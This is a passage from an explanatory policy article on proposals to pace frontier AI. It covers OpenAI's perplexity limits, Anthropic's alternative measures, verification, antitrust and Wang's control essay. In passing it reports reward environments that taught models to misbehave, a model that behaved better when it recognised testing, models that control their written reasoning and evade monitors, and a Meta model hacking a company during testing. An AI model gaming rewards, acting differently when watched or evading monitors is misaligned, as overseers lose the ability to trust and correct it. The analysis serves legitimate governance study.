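Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, Stanciuc reports. He also left the "other measurements" and the milestones largely undefined. A complete rule might, for example, bar every lab from training a base model below 0.72 on a shared test until an independent group has shown that a new kind of monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage. To write such a rule, the labs would have to agree on the score, the test text, the group and the standard the monitor must meet.

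The limit chosen would affect the labs differently. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76. If it accepted a limit above that, it would be agreeing that it had already gone too far, and it might have to stop using the model. A limit just below 0.76 would help labs that are behind, because they could catch up while OpenAI waited. But the labs can't easily tell who is behind, because each measures perplexity on its own text.

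Leaving the start date open is also risky. At the recent pace, OpenAI's score would fall by about 0.013 a month. If the labs kept training during five months of negotiations, a limit of 0.70 could be out of date by the time they agreed on it.

No lab, including OpenAI, appears to have agreed to a limit by early December. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but did not accept perplexity as a sufficient basis for a limit. The other signatories of the White House accord are obvious candidates for a limit, since they have already agreed to meet regularly about standards. But the accord includes no Chinese lab, so an agreement among its members would fall short of the international cooperation Pachocki wants.

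The proposal also does not include a way to enforce the limits. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not name anyone to decide disputes. Without an outside judge, each lab would calculate its own score and decide whether it had reached the milestone. Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, but OpenAI would have to give them a different assignment. METR's current work there concerns a reinforcement learning run, which happens after the pretraining that a perplexity limit would control.

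## Whether a shared limit could work

Before labs can agree to stop at the same perplexity, they need to calculate it the same way. They currently do not, but that is the easiest problem to solve. It would be harder to account for abilities that perplexity does not measure and to check models that nobody outside a lab has seen. The labs would also need a reason to keep the agreement, and US antitrust law might forbid it.

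### Making scores comparable

Perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss per token, so it depends on how a lab's tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two labs test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text (in English, a byte is usually one character) and measure loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 0.8 nats | 1.0 nat |
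| Perplexity | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The models predict the text equally well, because their total loss is the same. But a limit at a perplexity of 2.5 would stop Lab A and let Lab B continue. Lab A could get back above the limit by using longer tokens in its next model.

Bits per byte removes the difference by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which is the same for everyone:

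bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Any lab can do this calculation.

The labs would still have to agree on a text. OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761 on the company's private code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's reply, lists Anthropic's scores, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic cannot have tested its models on OpenAI's private code, so the roughly threefold gap between the two companies' scores doesn't show that Anthropic is that far ahead. Different units alone could produce the gap. If OpenAI's tokens averaged 3.2 bytes, for instance, 0.761 nats per token would be 0.238 nats per byte.

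A shared text containing only code would favour labs that train heavily on code, and might miss a large improvement in biology. A mixture would be fairer, but the labs' ranking would vary slightly with the mixture, so they would probably argue about which one to use.

Contamination is another problem. If the test text leaks into a model's training data, the model may partly memorise it and get a score that is too low. On a benchmark this error makes a lab's model look better, but under a limit it would make the lab stop too early. Labs would therefore have a good reason to keep the test text out of their training data, and also to remove anything that resembled it so that their models predicted it badly. A neutral organisation could make such filtering harder by keeping the text secret and replacing it regularly. It would need to run some older models on each new text to check whether it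 was easier to predict than the previous one.

Labs could start without a common test. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz argues that scores need not be comparable between labs at first, because changes in each lab's own models matter most. Each lab could then promise not to go more than, say, 5% below its current score. But a 5% improvement might bring much more dangerous abilities at one lab than at another, and the leading lab would stay ahead.

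### Why a lab might want a bad score

Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because labs can game benchmarks. That is a good argument when labs want to look as capable as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to look less capable. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks perplexity is especially easy to game in that direction.

Towards the end of pretraining, labs usually adjust a model in smaller steps, which lowers its loss. A lab could report a higher loss by changing that schedule, adding other training goals alongside predicting the next token, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks such changes could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. The lab would lose almost nothing by making them, because its customers and staff do not care about pretraining loss. The lab could get a bad score on a test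 of the finished model only by making its product worse or lying.

An evaluator could counter some of this by finishing the pretraining of the lab's checkpoint on a standard schedule and then measuring the loss. That would require deep access, some computing power and a clear line between pretraining and what follows. Labs could blur that line. Kaplan points out that a lab could move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement.

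### What perplexity misses

Even an honestly reported score leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table shows some of the figures from 机器之心. Losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
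|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
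| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's figures include a smaller reversal, in which its August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower capability score.

Loss is still informative over longer periods. Anthropic's November model, which the company uses internally, has the lowest loss and the highest capability score of any Claude model. But nobody has found a stable rate for converting one measure into the other. METR found that the capability index has not accelerated nearly as sharply as OpenAI's loss since early 2026.

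The reverse happened in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining scores were barely improving, but the best score on the public version of the index began to rise 90% faster that April, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This was around the time labs turned to reasoning models and focused more on reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series on LessWrong, includes a more recent argument that the same thing happened at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at different times. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes, while others attribute the later one to AI helping with the research. The data are sparse, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, a perplexity limit would have missed two of the biggest accelerations so far.

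People can also get more out of a model without training it further or changing its perplexity. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of its attempts. If it can make ten independent attempts and use a tool that recognises a correct answer, it will succeed about 89% of the time.

### Whether a limit would make training more dangerous

A lab that could not improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps starting from a smaller, cheaper base model. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than leaving pretraining unrestricted. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks and earn points. A mistake in how an environment awards points can teach a model to misbehave, and faulty environments contributed to some of the alignment incidents that Anthropic recently reported.

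He supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went into post-training together. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger and better pretrained models misbehaved less, which Kaplan attributes to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the large models that a pretraining limit would restrict.

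Some evidence also supports Pachocki. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, and 机器之心 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the models that labs use as monitors will improve too. That may be true, but Pachocki doubts that monitoring will keep up. If both men are right about the dangers, a limit would have to cover pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

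Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that labs could spend the wait finding better ways to train, then use everything they had learned at once when the limit was lifted. Anthropic itself did not stop its research when it recently put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that this delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, and the estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will take over research. But if it is even roughly right, stopping pretraining alone does little to delay dangerous abilities.

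### What Anthropic would measure instead

Anthropic was friendly to OpenAI's proposal all the same. Amodei welcomed the published scores as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities, according to Newsroom America. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution". Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with several other measures:

- the capabilities of the finished model, using something like the Epoch index
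- tests of whether a model can evade its monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people.

A combined rule that required a lab to stop as soon as any one measure reached its limit would close some of the gaps, and it could have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. But it would require negotiating more thresholds, some of them vague. For example, "how much research still involves people" could mean people who design experiments or people who click a button to approve them.

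Anthropic also proposes a waiting period between finishing a much more capable model and using it for AI research. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If labs applied the 14-day version throughout, the delay would be about two weeks. Both would do more than the pause in pretraining because they directly delay the use of models to build better ones. A waiting period doesn't require an exact capability score, but someone has to decide which models are capable enough for it to apply.

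Anthropic also added to the case against capping the computing power of each training run. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. California and New York use that figure as a threshold in their laws on frontier models. Kaplan thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single run.

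But he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, therefore prefers to cap a company's total spending on AI research and development. This would also slow the search for better training methods, which a perplexity limit does not do.

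It is unclear where Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs stand on a perplexity limit. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei. But that was ten weeks before Pachocki proposed a specific measure, and supporting a slower pace is much easier than accepting a numerical limit.

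### Who could check an unreleased model

OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November that scores 0.732 on its private test, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published the result. Any agreement would have to cover unreleased models like this one, so someone would have to check them inside the labs.

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as predicting it, so measuring a model's loss on 10 million tokens would take about one six-millionth of the computation needed to pretrain it on 20 trillion. An embedded evaluator could bring a secret text, measure the model's loss on it using the lab's machines, and take away only that number.

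The evaluator might not need to publish that number. METR has worked with internal data at both OpenAI and Anthropic. With both companies' permission, it could run the same text on their base models and announce only whether each had reached the limit. Neither lab would then have to show the other exactly how far along it was.

Confirming that the lab has presented its best model is much harder. A lab could submit one checkpoint for testing and withhold a stronger one. To rule this out, an evaluator would need a list of all the lab's large training runs and a way to confirm that it was complete. The evaluator could compare the total work done by the lab's chips with the runs the lab had declared, and ask about any computation not used in those runs.

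McCandlish's disclosure makes this kind of accounting less reassuring. If a lab has enough chips for 10²⁷ operations a month, a run of 8 × 10²⁵ would use 8% of one month's capacity. The lab could spread the run over several months or label it as a collection of experiments. To detect this, an evaluator would have to examine the code and data behind those experiments or talk to the people who ran them. OpenAI's current terms do not let Apollo or Transluce do this freely.

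Checking would be hardest across borders. If a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can measure the model's loss on any text, though the published version will often have been through post-training. That does not help with models the lab keeps to itself. Chinese labs would have little reason to admit American evaluators unless American labs accepted Chinese ones, and labs in both countries would worry about theft.

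### Why each lab may prefer to continue

Checking compliance matters because a lab may do better by breaking the agreement. In each cell of the table below, the first number is how good the outcome is for Lab A, and the second is how good it is for Lab B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
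| **Lab A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B stops, Lab A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Lab A therefore does better by continuing, whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both continue and get 2, although both would prefer to stop together and get 3.

A penalty can change this. Continuing is always worth 1 more than stopping, so the expected penalty has to be greater than 1. That means the penalty itself must be above 1 if evaluators catch every violation, and above 4 if they catch only a quarter of them.

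Each lab could also punish the other for cheating by resuming. Suppose the numbers are monthly and the agreement is for a year. If both labs keep it, each gets 36. If Lab A cheats for *k* months before Lab B finds out and resumes, Lab A gets 4*k* + 2(12 − *k*), or 24 + 2*k*. That exceeds 36 only if the cheating lasts more than six months, so fast detection could keep both labs in the agreement without a court or a fine. The calculation is optimistic, though, because it assumes that Lab A loses its advantage as soon as Lab B resumes. If cheating for several months gave Lab A a lasting lead, it might cheat even if it expected to be caught within six.

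The numbers would also change if labs were afraid enough of their own models. If Lab A thought racing ahead alone was worth only 2.5 because of the risk of disaster, it would prefer to stop as long as Lab B did too. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that labs are that worried. But *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review's warning that a company can advertise its technology by calling it dangerously powerful.

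The delay also shows how far companies could fall behind by waiting. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a new monitoring method took two years to develop and only American labs waited for it, Chinese labs could overtake them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. Amodei puts much less weight on such a deal.

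Amodei hopes competition can also encourage responsible practices. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could give companies more reason to keep an agreement, particularly since they compete fiercely for researchers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and that this encourages others to race. Recruits may well reward a company for admitting evaluators, but they are less likely to reward it for falling a year behind.

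### Whether the agreement would be legal

US law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to limit how good their products can be is an obvious target for an antitrust challenge. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that within a week of Amodei's September essay, American competition lawyers were warning that a joint slowdown might be illegal.

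By then, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they filed in federal court in Northern California on 18 September and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed, mainly on 12 September, to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

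The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to anything. A perplexity limit could remove that difficulty, because the labs would have agreed on a number and promised one another not to exceed it. Kaplan's wording sounds legally safer, since he writes that labs "could individually use this measure" and "could each adopt" common limits. But a court would probably look past the wording if the labs had negotiated the limits together.

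The labs could argue that a limit is a safety standard and that a catastrophe would hurt consumers far more than a slower upgrade. American courts have been sceptical of similar arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. The labs might distinguish their case by showing that they would still compete on price, reliability and everything else below the limit. The risk would be considerable, because plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

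Amodei anticipated the problem in September. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them, and that officials would not have to take part. A Justice Department letter promising not to prosecute would give the companies some comfort, but only an exemption passed by Congress would stop subscribers from suing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for such an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

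Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let the largest labs agree on prices or keep out new competitors in the name of safety. Congress could reduce that danger with a narrow exemption that covered only published safety limits, expired after a few years and let an outside evaluator handle the confidential scores. It could also set the limit itself, as some bills would let the government do. The labs would then need no exemption, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

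## Alexandr Wang's call to keep humans in control

On 22 November, the day Pachocki proposed shared limits, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He argued that superintelligence is close, that people will struggle to control it on the present course, and that the industry can still choose another. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the essay drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Wang wrote it in response to a mathematical proof and did not present it as a reply to California's lawsuit.

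### The evidence that superintelligence is near

The proof concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. Wang called the proof the clearest sign of a significant change and credited the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". He wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison.

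Kanchwala describes the rest of Wang's case in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang traces the shift to December 2024, when models began to excel at the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. He thinks coding is now nearly solved, and that models have also become powerful hackers and agents. He concludes that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. In his view, the remaining obstacles to AI greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

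Going from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in 23 months is strong evidence of rapid progress. Wang then argues, less convincingly, that models will be able to automate all AI research because it is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. The tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for machines. For example, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no computer could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

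AI research also depends on experiments, which Wang lists among the remaining obstacles. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and coding and six for running experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. If AI also chose experiments well enough that researchers could skip half of them, the project would take three weeks, and research would go about 3.3 times as fast.

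Gains of that size would be enormous if they lasted for years, but they are far from the sudden leap that many people in the industry expect. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every AI safety discussion in San Francisco centres on such a leap, in which AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes some threshold. Smith increasingly doubts that this is the right focus. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is closer to the smaller gains than to a sudden leap. Wang's argument can hold without the leap, since a few years of progress at double the earlier rate could still produce systems that people cannot control.

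### Whether people could stay in control

Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He expects AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor.

Suppose a lab needs 60 days to test a new model properly. If it finishes a new model every six months, it can test each one well before the next is ready. If AI shortens that interval to 30 days, the lab will have two newer models by the time it finishes testing the first, and it may already be using them to build another.

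Hardly anyone would dispute Wang's claim as worded, because he says "fully unconstrained". People disagree about how much constraint would be enough. One possible constraint is Anthropic's proposed waiting period before a lab uses a new model for AI research. In the example above, it would give the testers time to finish.

Wang finds it equally hard to imagine control over superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Nobody has defined what 1,000 times smarter would mean, so the number is best read as "enormously". If Wang is right, slowing down would only postpone the loss of control, because his claim is about how capable AI becomes, however long that takes. To keep control, labs would have to stop at some level of capability or discover a method of control that he cannot yet imagine.

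The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample. People may not understand how Claude reasons, but computers can check the proof, and by 23 November it had passed several important computer checks, according to Kanchwala. This kind of supervision works wherever an answer is much easier to check than to find.

Many important decisions can't be checked this way. If a superintelligence recommended a new pension system, no software could verify that the advice was good, and by the time the results were clear, the change might be hard to reverse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), similarly worries that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might keep the formal right to decide but have no basis for overruling a machine.

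### What Wang asks the labs to do

Wang accuses the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and assuming that the only problem is how to build it safely. In the title of his piece, he says superintelligence is arriving, which is consistent with this criticism if he means that it will arrive soon unless the industry changes course. He wrote in a later post that "this path is not inevitable".

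Some people at the labs do think this way. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and that the only future after it was rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. The employee did not want this but preferred it to everyone dying.

This belief can help make itself true, because a lab that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway has little reason to hold back. But it may also describe the race accurately, and Wang would need more than a change of attitude at one company to prove it wrong.

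Wang urges AI companies to prioritize safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He thinks this is not enough, and that companies should also decide what future they want and build technology that gives all people "greater agency and empowerment". He says this will probably require the whole industry to depart "meaningfully" from its "default path". He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

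None of these requests is specific enough for an outsider to check. A lab could claim to have left the default path by rewriting its mission statement or by forbidding its models to design their successors without human approval, but only the second would slow anything down. Pachocki's proposal, though incomplete, at least included something to measure.

The essay does not call for a halt and does not appear to commit Meta to anything. Kanchwala notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the default path.

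### How Meta's conduct compares

Wang defended Meta's record after the essay caused alarm. He wrote in a reply quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to ensure each step was safe. As examples, he said that safety concerns had led Meta to hold back its Muse models for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs, including Meta's own, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

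The delay is the better evidence, because a company loses revenue and customers when it holds back a product. But the delay applied to the public launch, and a lab can still use an unreleased model internally, where self-improvement would happen.

Zuckerberg's call would affect internal work, but "vast majority" could mean 60% or 95%. Limiting research to a share of computing power also wouldn't limit the total amount. If Meta used 80% of its computing power for customers and then doubled the total, the 20% left for research would double too. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure, and Lichtenberg reports that it has raised the bottom of that range at every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. Someone would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement, since engineers who use Muse to write code for the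 next Muse might call it ordinary product development.

In August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems, and Meta confirmed it. Postponing a launch would not have prevented this accident or OpenAI's July incident, because both happened during testing. The accident also makes Wang's assurance about rigorous processes harder to accept without evidence from outside Meta.

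In the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and would not release one that posed a high risk. Those thresholds covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI that improves itself. Meta made the assessments and decisions itself. Wang's warning would become a commitment if Meta published a threshold for self-improvement, promised to stop there, and had an outsider check.

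Meta's broader philosophy differs from the warning. In August, Zuckerberg called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He thought the danger was that a few institutions would control superintelligence, and that the remedy was to give it to everyone. He was surprised that so many AI developers were "filled with doom", and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make people largely irrelevant would rush to build it.

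Wang and Zuckerberg both want AI to empower individuals. If the main threat is a government or company with too much power, wide access to AI could help others resist it. But Wang is worried about systems that nobody controls, and giving everyone access to such a system does not obviously help. Zuckerberg might answer that many systems would restrain one another, but this assumes that enough of them would keep acting in people's interests.

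Meta also has a commercial reason to want a change of course. Anthropic produced the breakthrough that Wang was writing about, and any rule that slowed the leading lab would give Meta time to catch up. His argument could still be right, but it would be more persuasive if Meta first accepted a restriction that hurt its own business.

### How lawmakers used the essay

Within hours, two Democrats used Wang's warning to argue for laws much stricter than anything he had proposed. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker urged Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement", according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*.

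Ansari is an original co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Faisal reports that the bill would freeze the training, fine-tuning and release of models built with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and written safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison.

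That threshold is low by current standards. A lab with enough chips for 10²⁷ operations a month could perform 10²⁵ in about seven hours. The freeze would therefore cover much more than superintelligence and probably stop Meta's own work on new frontier models.

Lawmakers could reasonably quote Wang as an insider who admits the danger, and his doubts about controlling far smarter systems support some kind of ceiling. But those doubts do not show that the ceiling should be 10²⁵ operations, or that Wang would support the bill. Ansari already favoured a ban before Wang's essay appeared.

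The warning drew some support outside Congress and across party lines. Jon Favreau, who wrote speeches for President Obama, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop labs from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings people needed. But neither version of the bill had cleared a committee by late November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

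### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Other executives had raised the issue before Wang. By 4 November, Altman had argued that people must keep control of superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. At a New York Times event that month, he said gradually handing society's future over to AI was a "terrible idea". Neither he nor Wang named the company they had in mind.

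On 25 November, Mills (2026) linked their remarks to Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

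The view Mills describes has a serious argument behind it. If AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, people will suffer and die because someone insisted on making the decision themselves. Supporters compare this to driving, which they say people should do much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

The comparison works best where everyone agrees on what counts as success. Crashes per mile are a good measure for cars, and a city can withdraw a fleet that performs badly. Voters do not agree on a similar measure for tax policy or war, and a society that handed those decisions to a far more capable system might be unable to regain control of them.

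It is unclear how common the view is. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and expecting a handover is different from wanting one, as Teslo's acquaintance shows. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good".

Mills also cited several of Amodei's own remarks:

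- In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt.
- That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he suggested that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to people.
- In an essay that year he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps with human values as the basis.

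Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes his distinction between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He has mixed views on automating these tasks, but thinks more automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives.

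The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction, since safety-critical work can consist of tasks and an AI that leads a laboratory does not govern a country. The economy he described, in which AI systems decide whom to reward, is much closer to government, although he presented it as a possibility, not a plan.

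The line between governing and completing tasks can also become unclear. If a state lets an AI decide one disability claim and an official reviews the result, the AI is completing a task. But an AI is setting policy if it decides every claim and officials can no longer explain why some people are refused, even though nobody voted to let it govern. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it would need rules about review and appeal to prevent such a gradual handover.

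Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei thinks labs may need to restrict how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and may have to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses. Restricting AI's autonomy in development would affect Anthropic directly, because Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.

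He accused rival executives, without naming them, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. The criticism fits Wang's essay fairly well, though the delay to Muse partly counters it. Amodei also had commercial reasons to respond, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

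OpenAI tried to be more specific on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Wang's doubts about controlling far smarter systems lead to the same conclusion. Altman and Brockman say that the limits should evolve and that labs should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

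That is a little overstated. A threshold could hold a lab back for years, though probably only if someone outside the lab judged its safeguards.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks OpenAI's post is excellent and also opposes a handover, but objects that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects very strong pressure to let superintelligence decide once it exists, and he thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way. For example, a government that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not, even if its AI did exactly what it was told. He therefore thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence if nobody can come up with a good plan even for one that shares human goals.

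## How far the lawsuit explains these moves

OpenAI's assessor programme, Pachocki's proposal and Wang's essay all appeared within a week of the lawsuit, but some are more closely related to it than others. The programme addresses some of the failures Bonta alleges, while Wang works for a company that California did not sue.

| | Outside assessors at OpenAI | Pachocki's shared limits | Wang's essay |
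|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 November | 22 November | 22 November |
| First public sign of the idea | 12 September, when Altman matched Anthropic's pledge | 6 September, in Pachocki's essay on slowdowns | August, loosely, in Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence for everyone |
| Reason given | A clearer view of how labs manage risk; the White House accord | Models may soon improve faster than people can learn to monitor them | Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
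| Allegation it answers | Weak monitoring and misleading assurances, in part | Growing danger from more advanced models | None |
| Who could enforce it | OpenAI and each assessor, under their agreement | Nobody yet | Nobody |

The companies' stated reasons can't establish what caused the moves, because a company that has just been sued would rather not say the lawsuit prompted it to act. The dates of the preparatory work are better evidence.

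### What had begun before 16 November

The lawsuit can't be the reason the programme exists. Transluce's notice is dated 13 November, which indicates that Transluce had a deal with OpenAI before the suit, and the detailed terms probably took weeks to negotiate. Apollo had published its four claims on 1 October. OpenAI's description of METR's second assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz, links to a proposal that METR posted on 14 October.

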